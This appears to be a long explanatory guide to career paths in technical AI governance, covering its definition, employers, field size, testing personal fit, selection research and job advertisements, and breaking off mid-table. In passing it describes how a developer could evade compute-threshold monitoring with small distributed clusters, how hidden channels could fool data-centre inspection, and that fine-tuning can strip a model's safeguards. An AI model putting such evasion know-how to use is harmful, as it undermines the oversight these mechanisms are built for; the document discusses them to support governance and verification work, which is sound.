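# Career pathways into technical AI governance

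## What technical AI governance is and who does it

Technical AI governance is technical work that helps make rules for artificial intelligence effective. When legislators, regulators and AI companies set limits on what developers may build or release, somebody has to find out whether a given model is dangerous, how much computing power went into it, whether thieves could copy it, and whether two rival states could check each other's promises about it. The people who do this work include machine-learning researchers, chip designers, cryptographers and security engineers, and their employers range from small testing organisations to governments. The term is only a few years old, and there is still no standard way into the field.

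### Definition and functions

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It uses "technical" to mean the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related subjects, and "AI governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. This definition of governance is broad enough to include both treaties and a company's internal rule on when to release a model.

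They give the field three functions, one of which is to find where intervention is needed. Luca Righetti did this for biological weapons in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a pathogen, but governments can't judge the level of risk from test scores alone, so Righetti built a simple model to convert scores into risk. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives his estimate for a scenario in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Eleven outside reviewers arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty.

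Technical work can also help decision-makers compare options. Several rules and proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which regulators count in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Robi Rahman of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) simulated what happens if a developer spreads training over many small sites. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its technical governance team's recent papers, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations, the highest threshold now in regulation, using under $4 billion of hardware in clusters too small to trigger monitoring. The cost is unappealing but not prohibitive, so the threshold needs support from measures such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

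The remaining function is to design mechanisms for enforcement or compliance. An inspector could check what a data centre has been computing by re-running the same inputs on separate machines and comparing the outputs. But chips do not always give identical results, and if the inspector has to accept an approximate match, a cheat can hide information in the differences. Naci Cankaya traced most of the variation to how a developer arranges its hardware and software. MIRI reports that an inspector who knows those details can reproduce a trained model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware.

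### The taxonomy

Reuel and colleagues sort the open problems by target and capacity. Targets are the parts of an AI system that governance might act on: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Capacities are what a governing body needs to be able to do.

| Capacity | Meaning | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating systems and their effects on society | Telling AI training apart from other uses of chips |
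| Access | Letting outsiders examine models and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Opening a model to third-party researchers |
| Verification | Checking claims about how a system was built and behaves | Confirming where a chip is |
| Security | Protecting components from theft and tampering | Preventing model theft |
| Operationalization | Turning principles and laws into procedures or standards | Translating policy goals into requirements |
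| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and what it does to society | Mapping the supply chain |

Assessment, access, verification and security each combine with all four targets, which makes sixteen cells. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring apply across the targets. Reuel and colleagues do not claim that the grid is complete or that the problems in it have solutions. They describe many of the tools as hypothetical and warn that some could do harm. For example, a device that reveals who is training a very large model could be used to spy on people who use the same hardware legitimately.

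### Four pieces of work

One example of model evaluation work is that of the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. Its public *Frontier AI Trends Report* condenses two years of testing and is meant to give officials who cannot run such tests themselves a shared body of evidence. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. The institute also builds tools for other evaluators. According to its staff, one of these is Transect, open-source software for following what an AI agent did during a large test and checking one's interpretation against the transcript.

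In work on computing power, Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that detects when a graphics processor, the kind of chip on which developers train AI, is doing machine-learning training. Distinguishing training from other workloads matters because a rule against unapproved training should not restrict physics simulations or the everyday running of finished models. The classifier relies on memory use, power consumption and similar signals, so an inspector doesn't need to read anything stored on the chip. Reuel and colleagues had already listed this classification problem, along with the harder one of customers who deliberately disguise their workloads. The MIRI paper describes a method for building classifiers for that harder case.

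Cankaya and four co-authors propose a device for data centres that uses methods from information security, though so far it exists only as a design. Every wire into or out of the building would pass through a gateway whose design all parties know. The gateway would strip out hidden channels in the traffic and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. A copy of the hash would go to a store outside the building. Without ever seeing the data, auditors could challenge the owner to send an input again and confirm that the hashes match, which would make it much harder to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

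GovAI researchers proposed STREAM, a technical standard for how companies report their tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities when they publish the model. It is meant to promote transparency, so a company that announces a reassuring result should also report how it reached that result.

### Where the field ends

The field closest to technical AI governance is research that makes models safer. Reuel and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that technical AI governance does not aim to improve the safety of AI systems directly, and they cover such measures only where these support governance. That exception is broad enough for their catalogue to include models that resist harmful modification and methods for making a model unlearn something, and a safety researcher could do the same technical work on either. Soder and Wei's proposal for a 2026 conference workshop, *Second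 Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, keeps the same definition but lists "safeguards" among its examples, alongside evaluations and access controls. Because the two fields share methods, they have to be told apart by what their results are for.

Non-technical policy work draws on law, economics, politics and philosophy, but a single AI governance project can include both technical and non-technical work. Aaron Scher's paper for MIRI on verifying restrictions on AI research covers more than 20 options, including automated review of training code. The option it identifies as easiest, whistleblower protection, requires no technical research. Jobs can also combine the two kinds of work. *Technical governance*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that some roles involve more writing and talking about technical subjects than building things.

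A good deal of corporate AI compliance software falls within technical AI governance as Reuel and colleagues define it. They include tools for complying with mandated requirements, and they compare the field to the technology that supports financial regulation. *Traccia* (2026), for example, presents a platform that records what a firm's AI systems do in operation and ties those records to the firm's policies and legal duties. Most compliance software differs from the work in this career path in the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. A firm that logs its customer-service chatbot is usually worried about its own legal exposure, whereas people who enter technical governance with large-scale risk in mind are worried about harm to whole societies or to humanity.

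Some work is hard to classify, such as that of an evaluator inside an AI company who tests an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge of biology. The test is technical governance if the company uses the score to make a release decision under its safety policy or sends it to a regulator, but safety research if the training team uses it to remove that knowledge. Many evaluators presumably do both, and their job titles won't show which. In-house testing also raises the worry that the company is checking itself. GovAI researchers have developed a framework for outside reviews of whether companies keep their own safety commitments.

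The other case is a chip engineer who writes a memo advising a regulator on which chip specifications an export rule should name. The engineer builds nothing, but the memo fits the definition because it is technical analysis that supports governance. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, the 2022 post that gave this category its name, lists advising as a separate kind of work and notes that people could do much of it part time while employed at a hardware company. Whether to include the engineer in a headcount of the field is a separate question, since two weeks of advice a year is about 4% of a full-time job. A memo written to protect the employer's sales by weakening the rule would fail the post's test, because it would make the rule less likely to succeed.

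### Who employs people to do it

Third-party auditors and evaluators check AI companies from outside. 80,000 Hours highlights METR, which tests whether models have dangerous capabilities, and expects this group to grow as laws begin to require audits. Think tanks produce analysis for officials and companies. In 2025, GovAI expanded its research team from 11 to 17 people and set up separate teams for risk management and threat modelling, though not all of its research is technical. That year it also produced a review of public opinion on AI. Some nonprofits are neither auditors nor think tanks, such as Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts trends in AI development.

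AI companies have internal teams for information security, model evaluations and the policies that tie safety measures to a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind, for example, took on people from GovAI's training programmes in 2025. The clearest current example among government bodies is the AI Security Institute, which reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. In the United States, the relevant offices are mostly in the Department of Commerce, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards and the Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls.

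### The 2022 post and the size of the field

Technical AI governance work began before it had a name. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo traces research on verifying compliance with AI rules to a 2020 paper, published a month before GPT-3, by authors from companies, universities and think tanks. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) later named the wider category. It argued that people who wanted to improve the course of AI tended to see two options, technical research on aligning AI with human intentions or non-technical governance work, and proposed technical work on governance as a third.

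The argument is that a rule or treaty on AI works only if somebody can catch violators, and that governments will accept only methods that are affordable and do not expose commercial or military secrets. No such methods existed, so engineers would have to invent them, much as nuclear inspectors depend on specialised equipment. The post defines technical work in AI governance as work that is technical or draws heavily on technical expertise, and that helps mainly by making governance interventions more likely to succeed. Its original list included hardware engineering, information security, forecasting, standards, grantmaking and advice. A later update added that the list had missed or under-emphasised several areas, including model evaluations, which shows how quickly the field has changed.

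The post put the number of people at about 8 to 15 full-time equivalents. This estimate came from one unnamed "involved expert", with no published method, and covered only work focused on especially large-scale risks. Significantly more people were doing similar work with other concerns, according to a footnote. Even if the expert's estimate was too low by a factor of three, the field had only about 45 full-time equivalents at most. Newcomers to a field this small would often need a lot of initiative, according to the post, because there were not yet "very streamlined career pipelines" for most of the work.

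No headcount of technical AI governance appears to exist for 2025 or 2026. The closest source, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical AI safety, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical AI governance is split between these categories. Someone who tests models for METR fits in the technical total, while someone who studies compute thresholds at a think tank may well be in the non-technical one. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated safety staffing at AI companies and concluded that these staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, but the estimate covers safety work in general.

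Attendance figures are a rougher guide to the field's size. *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (TAIG @ ICML, 2025) records 225 people at the social event after the field's first workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The event was open to anyone interested, so many of them probably had jobs outside the field. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, initiated a workshop on verification alone, where about 40 people met for several days. Cankaya reports on that meeting in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* and describes the research community as still in its infancy and short of talent, funding and people to coordinate it.

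Even so, the field has very probably outgrown the 2022 estimate. The AI Security Institute's technical staff is more than six times the top of that range, so if even one in six of them does technical AI governance work under the strictest definition, the institute alone exceeds the estimate. A total in the low hundreds would fit these partial figures, but nobody has counted.

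## What personal fit means and how a test can measure it

Personal fit is how well a person can expect to do in a kind of work, compared with their other realistic options. Technical AI governance has perhaps a few hundred people in it, so newcomers have few examples to compare themselves with, and many will have to judge their fit before they have met anyone who does the work for a living.

### Putting a number on fit

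80,000 Hours' *Personal fit*, from a series that the organisation stopped updating in 2023, defines fit as a ratio. The top of the ratio is the productivity a person would have in a job in the long term, and the bottom is the average productivity of the other people likely to take that job. Someone with a ratio of 1 would be average, and someone with a ratio of 2 would get twice as much done as the typical person in the post. To compare jobs, the article multiplies:

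total impact = average impact of the job × personal fit

An engineer might be 1.2 times as productive as a typical tester of AI models, but three times as productive as a typical adviser on chip export rules. Even if the typical tester does twice as much good as the typical adviser, this engineer would do more good as an adviser (3 units against 2.4, where a typical adviser does 1). The numbers are invented, but they show why the comparison with other options belongs in the definition of personal fit. If the engineer compared themselves only with other testers, they would find they were above average and miss the better option.

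The ratio leaves out what everyone else is doing. The *Personal fit* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, points out that the ratio measures absolute advantage, and that comparative advantage starts to matter once people can coordinate. If ten people can test models and only one of them also understands chips, the group may do best with that person working on chips, even if they would be slightly better at testing. Technical AI governance has had such shortages. An April 2023 update to *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* said that some categories, such as hardware engineering, still had only a handful of people.

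Fit matters more where output varies widely between people. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in a range of fields, which found that the top 10% of performers made about half of all contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. Some of that gap is luck, since equally able researchers can pick questions that turn out to differ greatly in difficulty, so the figures overstate how much a person could gain by choosing work that fits.

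### Interest, credentials and admission

People easily mistake interest in a subject for fit. 80,000 Hours considers excitement an unreliable predictor of success, but treats a lack of it as a warning because most jobs take years of effort to do well. Its current guide, *How to find the right career for you*, adds that people tend to picture a job's status and overlook what the work is like hour by hour. For example, someone who loves arguing about AI treaties may hate spending a week working out why two chips give slightly different outputs.

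Credentials record how someone did in an earlier, usually different, setting, but they can help with a rough first estimate of fit. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a graduate student in the top quarter of a class where about half go on to academic careers. That student could guess that they would end up in the top half of academics. But earning another credential is a slow way to find out whether one can do a new kind of work. The EA Forum post *Can/should we define quick tests of personal skill* complains that career advice often amounts to "major in this" or "get into that graduate school". By the time students reach classes hard enough to test them, it is late to change direction. The post calls instead for sets of tests that range from cheap to expensive.

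Admission to a programme depends on the applicant, the number of places, who else applies and which topics the mentors want to work on. A person can also suit the work but not the programme. *Applying to MATS*, a guide to a large AI safety research fellowship with a technical governance track, suggests that people who mainly want a structured curriculum or a line on their CV may want to reconsider applying. Offers and rejections are still evidence about fit, but one is much stronger evidence than the other, as the arithmetic below shows.

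### What makes a trial informative

A test of fit is a limited trial of the work whose result should change a person's estimate of their fit. The trial should resemble the job. Personnel psychologists distinguish "samples", which have people do part of the work, from "signs", which measure a general trait the work is thought to need. For a would-be evaluator, re-running a published test of a model and writing up the result is a sample, while a set of logic puzzles is a sign. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that samples predict performance better on average.

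Jobs in technical governance range from building monitoring tools to briefing officials, so people learn little about their fit for one by trying another. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to try some highly technical work, a policy internship and a job in industry.

A test's length also affects how closely it resembles the job. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach by making a full effort for a short time, from typical performance over a long period. Most people can push themselves through a weekend competition, but a four-week project is more likely to include the dull parts of the work and to show whether the person keeps working when nobody is watching.

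Newcomers also need somebody who knows the work to judge theirs, since a beginner can't easily tell a sound evaluation report from one that merely looks sound. 80,000 Hours recommends asking people who have recruited in the field, and averaging five or more opinions because any one expert is often wrong. It also suggests comparing how fast one improves with how fast others of similar experience do. This comparison seems right for technical governance, where many entrants come from another discipline and their first attempt mostly shows what they have not yet learned.

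Trials of fit are best run in order of the time they take, starting with the shortest. The 80,000 Hours guide suggests beginning with two to five hours of reading and a two-hour conversation with someone in the area. The next step is three more conversations and a book or two, which take about 20 hours, followed by a project of one to four weeks. Commitments of two to 24 months, such as an internship or a degree, come last. The guide recommends reassessing after every step.

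A test of personal fit is worth doing only if the result could change the person's choice. Someone who has already decided to apply for a job next month may still learn useful skills from a small project, but it would serve only as training.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It uses a prior, which is the estimate made before seeing the evidence, along with the chance of seeing that evidence if the idea is true and the chance if it is false. The numbers in this example are made up.

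Suppose that people with a certain background have a 20% chance of being well suited to technical AI governance. They try a small project, and an experienced evaluator passes or fails the result. Of those who are well suited, 70% pass, and so do 30% of the others. The chance that someone who passes is well suited is then

(0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

For example, among 1,000 such people, 200 are well suited and 800 are not. If 140 of the 200 and 240 of the 800 pass the trial, then 140 of the 380 who pass are well suited. The table also includes a selective fellowship that admits 10% of well-suited applicants and 2% of the others.

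| Group | Well suited | Others | Share well suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before any test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Pass the small trial | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| Fail the small trial | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| Receive a fellowship offer | 20 | 16 | 56% |
| Receive a fellowship rejection | 180 | 784 | 19% |

An offer from the fellowship is stronger evidence than a pass in the trial. A rejection is almost no evidence, because the fellowship turns away 90% of the people who would be good at the work. If rejections were independent, about ten would lower the estimate as much as one failed trial. They are probably not independent, since an applicant sends much the same CV and answers to each programme, so ten rejections would lower the estimate by less than one failed trial.

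The 80,000 Hours guide advises people to apply for lots of jobs as an experiment and see which lead to offers, on the grounds that employers have watched many people succeed and fail. This works well for the few who get offers, but most applicants to highly selective programmes will get only rejections and would learn more from the small project.

Whether a trial's result matters depends on how confident the person needs to be before acting. Someone who would start applying for jobs at 30% confidence should run the trial, because a pass would raise their estimate above 30%. Someone who would leave a secure career only at 50% would stay in it after either result. Two passes in separate trials would raise that person's estimate to about 58%, provided the trials do not share the same flaws, while one pass and one failure would cancel out and leave it at 20%.

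The results depend most on the gap between the two pass rates. If a lenient assessor passed 60% of unsuited people instead of 30%, a pass would raise the estimate only from 20% to 23%. The prior also matters. If a person starts at 50%, the original trial moves the estimate to 70% after a pass and 30% after a failure. Nobody has published a base rate for technical AI governance, so any prior is a guess based on the person's record in similar work. The example also treats fit as something people either have or lack, but the ratio defined above varies by degree and can change with training.

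### How well selection methods predict performance

Employers have studied a similar problem for a century. They measure a selection method by its validity, which is the correlation between its results and later job performance. A validity of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means perfect prediction. For two decades the usual reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which ranked work samples highest. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered most of the 1998 figures.

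| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Low end of the 2022 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Match of interests | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

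The main reason for the change is a statistical correction. Researchers can usually measure performance only among people an employer has hired, whose test scores vary less than applicants' scores do. This makes a test look less predictive than it would be among applicants, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. Earlier summaries took the size of the adjustment from studies that followed applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested current employees, whom the employer had chosen by some other method.

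Sackett and colleagues calculate that choosing the top half of applicants on the test itself shrinks the spread of scores to 60% of its original size, which calls for a 67% upward correction. If the employer instead used another method that correlates with the test at 0.5 or less, the spread normally stays above 90% of its original size, and the right correction is small.

In criticising the revision, Oh, Le and Roth describe conditions in which the spread narrows considerably even among current employees. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen, but say it requires a hiring method that correlates above 0.70 with the new test and an employer who hires at most one applicant in ten. They consider it implausible that the typical study met both conditions. The true values may therefore be somewhat higher than the revised ones, but they seem unlikely to be as high as the 1998 figures.

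Even the best methods predict performance only weakly on their own. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers planned questions and interviewers rate the answers, account for about 18% of the differences in performance, and work samples account for about 11%. These shares are the squares of each method's average correlation with performance. The correlations vary widely between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80% run from 0.18 to 0.66. Combining methods helps. Six common measures together reach a correlation of 0.61 on the revised figures.

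80,000 Hours' discontinued article on fit still gives the best predictors a correlation of 0.5 to 0.65, while the organisation's current guide uses the revised values. That guide calls matching people to jobs by interest one of the worst predictors. This is a little harsh, because the revision raised the correlation for interests to 0.24, but the range includes zero, so interests are a poor basis for predicting fit.

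The revised figures make the worked example look optimistic. Suppose that performance and trial scores both follow a bell curve, that "well suited" means the top fifth of performers, and that 38% of people pass. The example's pass rates of 70% and 30% would then require a correlation of about 0.55, close to the old figure for work samples. With the new figure of 0.33, a pass would raise the estimated chance of being well suited from 20% to about 30%, and a failure would lower it to about 14%. A small trial is still much more informative than a fellowship rejection, but people should not base a career decision on one result of either kind.

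Applying these studies to newcomers takes some care. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and job knowledge tests do not suit entry-level jobs where people learn the skills after they start. Most of the research also predicts performance over only the next couple of years, according to 80,000 Hours, but someone choosing a career wants to know about a much longer period.

### Evidence from an AI safety fellowship

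More direct evidence may come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of analyses dated 10 May that compares applications to MATS with what happened afterwards. Its site names no author and carries no MATS branding, and no official MATS publication appears to support it. Its figures for the latest cohort, about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, match MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement, but anyone could have copied them. Because its authorship is unconfirmed, its results are best read as provisional.

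The analysis *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well information available at the application stage, such as education, coding scores and reviewers' ratings, predicts the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. This information explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in one cohort of 57 fellows, 34% in the next (67 fellows) and 26% in the one after that (55 fellows). The accompanying text gives the share as below 25%, and the overview gives it as "at most ~25%", but two of the three figures in the table are higher.

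Those figures probably overstate how predictive the application process is, because a statistical model with few people and many features will match some of the noise by chance. The analysis appears to use five features for the earliest cohort and nine for the later ones, and the standard correction would reduce the shares to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. None of the results covers the technical governance track separately.

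In *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, coding test scores predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for a useless test. Yet among the fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Chance alone could move each of these by about 0.25 in either direction, but together they make a strong positive relationship among fellows unlikely.

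The evidence is too weak to support the overview's recommendation to drop the test or give it less weight, because mentors rated only applicants who were admitted. An applicant admitted despite a weak coding score presumably had another strength, such as good research, which could hide a real benefit from coding skill. Selection also probably narrowed the range of scores more here than in the workplace studies, since MATS is highly selective and the coding test was part of its selection process. The test could therefore be quite good at screening out people who would have struggled and still show no correlation among those admitted.

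Mentors' ratings are also a blunt measure of performance. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average scores between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts. The overview finds that a single general impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in the four qualities mentors rated, so a mentor who liked a fellow's research probably rated the other qualities higher too. The earlier *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* shows similar bunching. For 94% of participants, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the person continuing the research at 7 out of 10 or higher.

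A different exercise was more like the work itself. In *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 393 applicants for empirical research places assessed a hypothetical research direction. Of those in the top tier, 47% had at least one group of mentors rank them as candidates they would take, compared with 12% of those in the bottom tier. This shows that the exercise measures something mentors look for in applicants. We don't know whether it predicts how people perform once they start, because the fellows in that cohort had no ratings yet.

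In the same exercise, reviewers flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools. This group's average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4. Mentors ranked only three of them. AI tools create a problem for anyone who designs a trial now and for people who test themselves at home, because these tools can produce a respectable memo or evaluation script that reveals little about the person who asked for it. An assessor would learn more by asking people about the choices they made than by seeing only the finished work.

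## What expertise the work requires

Newcomers need to know which skills the jobs involve, because a trial can show their fit only for the skills it uses. Technical AI governance draws on four kinds of expertise: depth in one technical area, knowledge of how institutions make decisions, the ability to explain technical matters to non-specialists, and judgement about questions that are still poorly defined. Most jobs need more than one of these, though few people have all four.

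### Four kinds of expertise

US export controls on AI chips show why the work requires deep technical knowledge. The October 2022 rules set a performance threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, the chip designer Nvidia was within months offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification altered just enough to fall below the threshold. Someone who has designed chips can tell a regulator which specifications a manufacturer could change cheaply, and which it couldn't change without making the chip much worse at training AI.

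*Techies Wanted*, an essay that encourages people with technical backgrounds to consider AI policy, lists different useful backgrounds for each area. For controls on computing power, it lists chip design, cryptography and experience with secure hardware. For model evaluations, it lists programming, machine learning and experimental design, and for some posts the ability to turn a vague concept into something measurable. A social scientist may know experimental design better than an engineer. People who protect models from theft need the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would.

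A chip designer with good policy advice may still not know who could act on it. To propose that exported AI chips report their location, for example, the designer has to find out which office could impose the rule, whether existing law lets it do so, and who else would have to agree. It also helps to know how officials use proposals. According to *Techies Wanted*, members of Congress have few staff and often adopt think tanks' ideas with little modification. A proposal that leaves the details for later may therefore go nowhere. This knowledge is mostly specific to one government, so someone who understands how British ministries work could be nearly a beginner in Washington.

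*Techies Wanted* also describes an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safeguards, so anyone who can download a model can probably afford to strip them out. After learning this, the policymaker reportedly came to favour restricting the open release of some models. The story is second-hand, but it shows that the technical content can be elementary, and that the skill lies in noticing when a listener lacks a fact that bears on the decision.

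The work also requires judgement about poorly posed questions, such as "how good will decentralised AI training get?" Decentralised training spreads the work over many sites instead of one large data centre. "Good" could refer to the extra cost compared with a single site, the largest model anyone could train this way, or the chance of doing it unnoticed. An engineer could work on any of these, but a regulator who relies on computing thresholds mainly needs to know what it would cost a developer to evade them. Robi Rahman's simulation, described earlier, estimates that cost. Much of the value of such work depends on choosing the right version of the question before anyone writes code.

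### What employers wanted in 2023

The question about decentralised training comes from Sam Clarke, who in 2023 interviewed people hiring in AI governance at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning he planned the topics but could follow up on the answers. He described the number of interviewees only as small. He also talked to two people specifically about technical work.

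Every organisation wanted people to develop policy, meaning concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do. Clarke thought few people could do this because it requires two different skills: judging whether a policy would do good on balance, and working out exactly what people inside an institution would have to do to carry it out.

Organisations could contract out some technical work to engineers outside the field, but it would be hard to contract out questions that change as one works on them, such as the one about decentralised training. Clarke concluded that technical researchers who could handle such questions were especially scarce. The explanation is convincing, but the evidence for a shortage is thin, since this part of the project is based on those two conversations.

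Some interviewees also described common weaknesses among junior researchers. Many knew too few facts, for example about how a particular government makes policy, how developers train advanced models, or how countries had regulated cybersecurity. They often put too much effort into learning who was working on what, knowledge that employers considered useful but easy to pick up. Some wrote poorly or had trouble breaking a complex question into parts. Some roles in companies and government also required more visible maturity and professionalism. Clarke presented these observations as anecdotal.

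The interviews are dated, since they took place before the EU set up its AI Office in 2024, but later job advertisements suggest that employers still want people who can frame questions. In 2025, GovAI asked *Research Fellow* applicants to explain how the job would help them have a large impact, and said that those who reached the work test might also have to write a research agenda for their first two years. In 2026, it made that agenda a fixed part of the process, asked for a research proposal with "a well-reasoned path to impact", and added an abstract reasoning assessment. The AI Security Institute, a government body, similarly required "strong research taste", experience of developing new governance products, and very strong writing for its 2025 *Safeguards Technical Governance Researcher* post.

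The biggest change since 2023 is that there are now rules to enforce. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 posts for 2027, subject to budget, to enforce the EU's AI Act. The Office's technology specialists may run evaluations and investigate possible infringements alongside lawyers. An investigator can usually start with a legal duty and a particular company, so at least some of the new work is better defined than the work Clarke's interviewees had in mind.

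### The dispute over technical depth

Advisers disagree about how much technical knowledge newcomers need. 80,000 Hours says that people with credentials they might consider modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science, often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington. *Techies Wanted* says that for think tanks, a computer science degree with a couple of AI classes, or a couple of years at a machine-learning start-up, is probably enough. The argument is that many decision-makers lack basic facts, so someone who knows and can explain them is already useful.

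The argument for deeper expertise is that a modest background won't solve the field's open problems. Two AI classes don't teach someone how to verify what a chip has been computing while its owner tries to deceive the inspector. Someone with shallow expertise can also do harm by assuring an official that a flawed method works. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying that technical governance research requires many of the same skills as AI safety research. When the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described people it hoped would enter AI governance, its examples included a hardware engineer at a leading chip company and a security specialist who had played a pivotal role in protecting a major firm's systems.

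Much of the disagreement about required expertise comes from grouping jobs that apply technical results with jobs that produce them. The remaining question is how many employers will accept modest credentials. 80,000 Hours consulted experts but gives no figures on that question, so job advertisements are a useful check.

### Eight recent job advertisements

Four of the eight posts were at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), three of them in its AI testing centre, CAISI. For the centre, NIST sought a member of technical staff to evaluate American and foreign models, a research scientist to study AI systems in real-world settings, and an *AI Standards Architect* (2026) to draft technical guidelines. The fourth post, outside the centre, was for a coordinator to represent NIST in standards bodies.

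The other four were the European Commission's technology specialist, GovAI's research fellow, a researcher on an AI Security Institute team that studies how to keep evaluations reliable as models become less transparent, and a security engineer at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing advanced AI. AVERI's *Security Research Engineer* describes the engineer's duties.

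| Post | Expertise demanded | Credentials and other skills |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, technology specialist | One or more of ten specialisms, from AI infrastructure to forecasting, or a mix of skills | No degree subject or years of experience listed; must explain complex ideas clearly; regulatory experience an asset |
| NIST, member of technical staff | At least a year of mid-level AI research or software work | Education does not count; must communicate findings to officials |
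| NIST, research scientist | Peer-reviewed publications; AI research carried out from start to finish | Oral communication |
| NIST, standards architect | A year of testing or researching AI models, or three years of doctoral study | Bachelor's degree in computer science, or another with 30 semester hours of computing and mathematics; negotiation |
| NIST, standards coordinator | At least a year of research or development on AI tools | Computer science degree, or social science degree or equivalent experience; influencing and negotiating |
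| AI Security Institute, researcher | A public record of relevant, high-quality work | Blog posts count as well as technical publications |
| GovAI, research fellow | Established expertise in a relevant domain, technical or not | No strict educational requirement; judgement about research priorities |
| AVERI, security research engineer | Cybersecurity, cryptography, privacy technology and coding | Must explain risks to non-technical people |

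None of the eight advertisements presents a bachelor's degree as enough. NIST requires one for the standards architect, plus a year of relevant work or further study. For the member of technical staff, NIST won't consider education at all. The Commission's list is the most flexible, since one of its ten specialisms is open to strong general software engineers with a demonstrable interest in AI. An older call, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, asked for a master's degree and at least a year's technical experience. The 2026 call lists neither requirement for technology specialists, though the EU's general rules for the grade still apply.

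Demand for a research scientist's skills is also fairly narrow. Only NIST's research scientist role requires peer-reviewed publications. The AI Security Institute wants comparable evidence of quality but accepts it in any form, and GovAI's fellows can be experts in US policy rather than a technical field.

Nearly all the employers want people who can communicate. At least seven of the eight posts involve explaining, persuading or negotiating, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, also wanted a security researcher who could make complex material accessible to "a non-expert policy audience". 80,000 Hours reports that several experts considered acting as a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations one of the most useful skills in this career.

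These advertisements can't settle the dispute. The sample has no congressional office, traditional Washington think tank or AI company, and the claim about modest credentials is most plausible for the first two. Several of the posts are also for experienced people; GovAI has a separate one-year position for researchers with a shorter record. The people employers hire may also differ from those they advertise for. CAISI, which advertised three of the posts, had no teams hiring at the end of September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's new name.

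For now, it seems safest to assume that a computer science degree makes someone useful in a policy office but does not by itself qualify them for a technical post. Most of these employers also want a year or more of relevant experience, or a piece of work that others can inspect.

### Ways to acquire it

People can build expertise through a degree, a job in the chip or security industry, a post in government, or independent study. The times below are rough estimates for someone starting each route, and they vary by country.

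| Route | Time | Cost | What reading alone won't teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 3–4 years for a bachelor's, 1–2 for a master's, 4–6 for a doctorate | Tuition and lost pay, though many doctorates are funded | Taking a research question through failure and criticism |
| Chip or security industry | 2–5 years to become a useful specialist | None in money, as the job pays; years away from governance | Unpublished engineering practice, and how attacks and workarounds happen |
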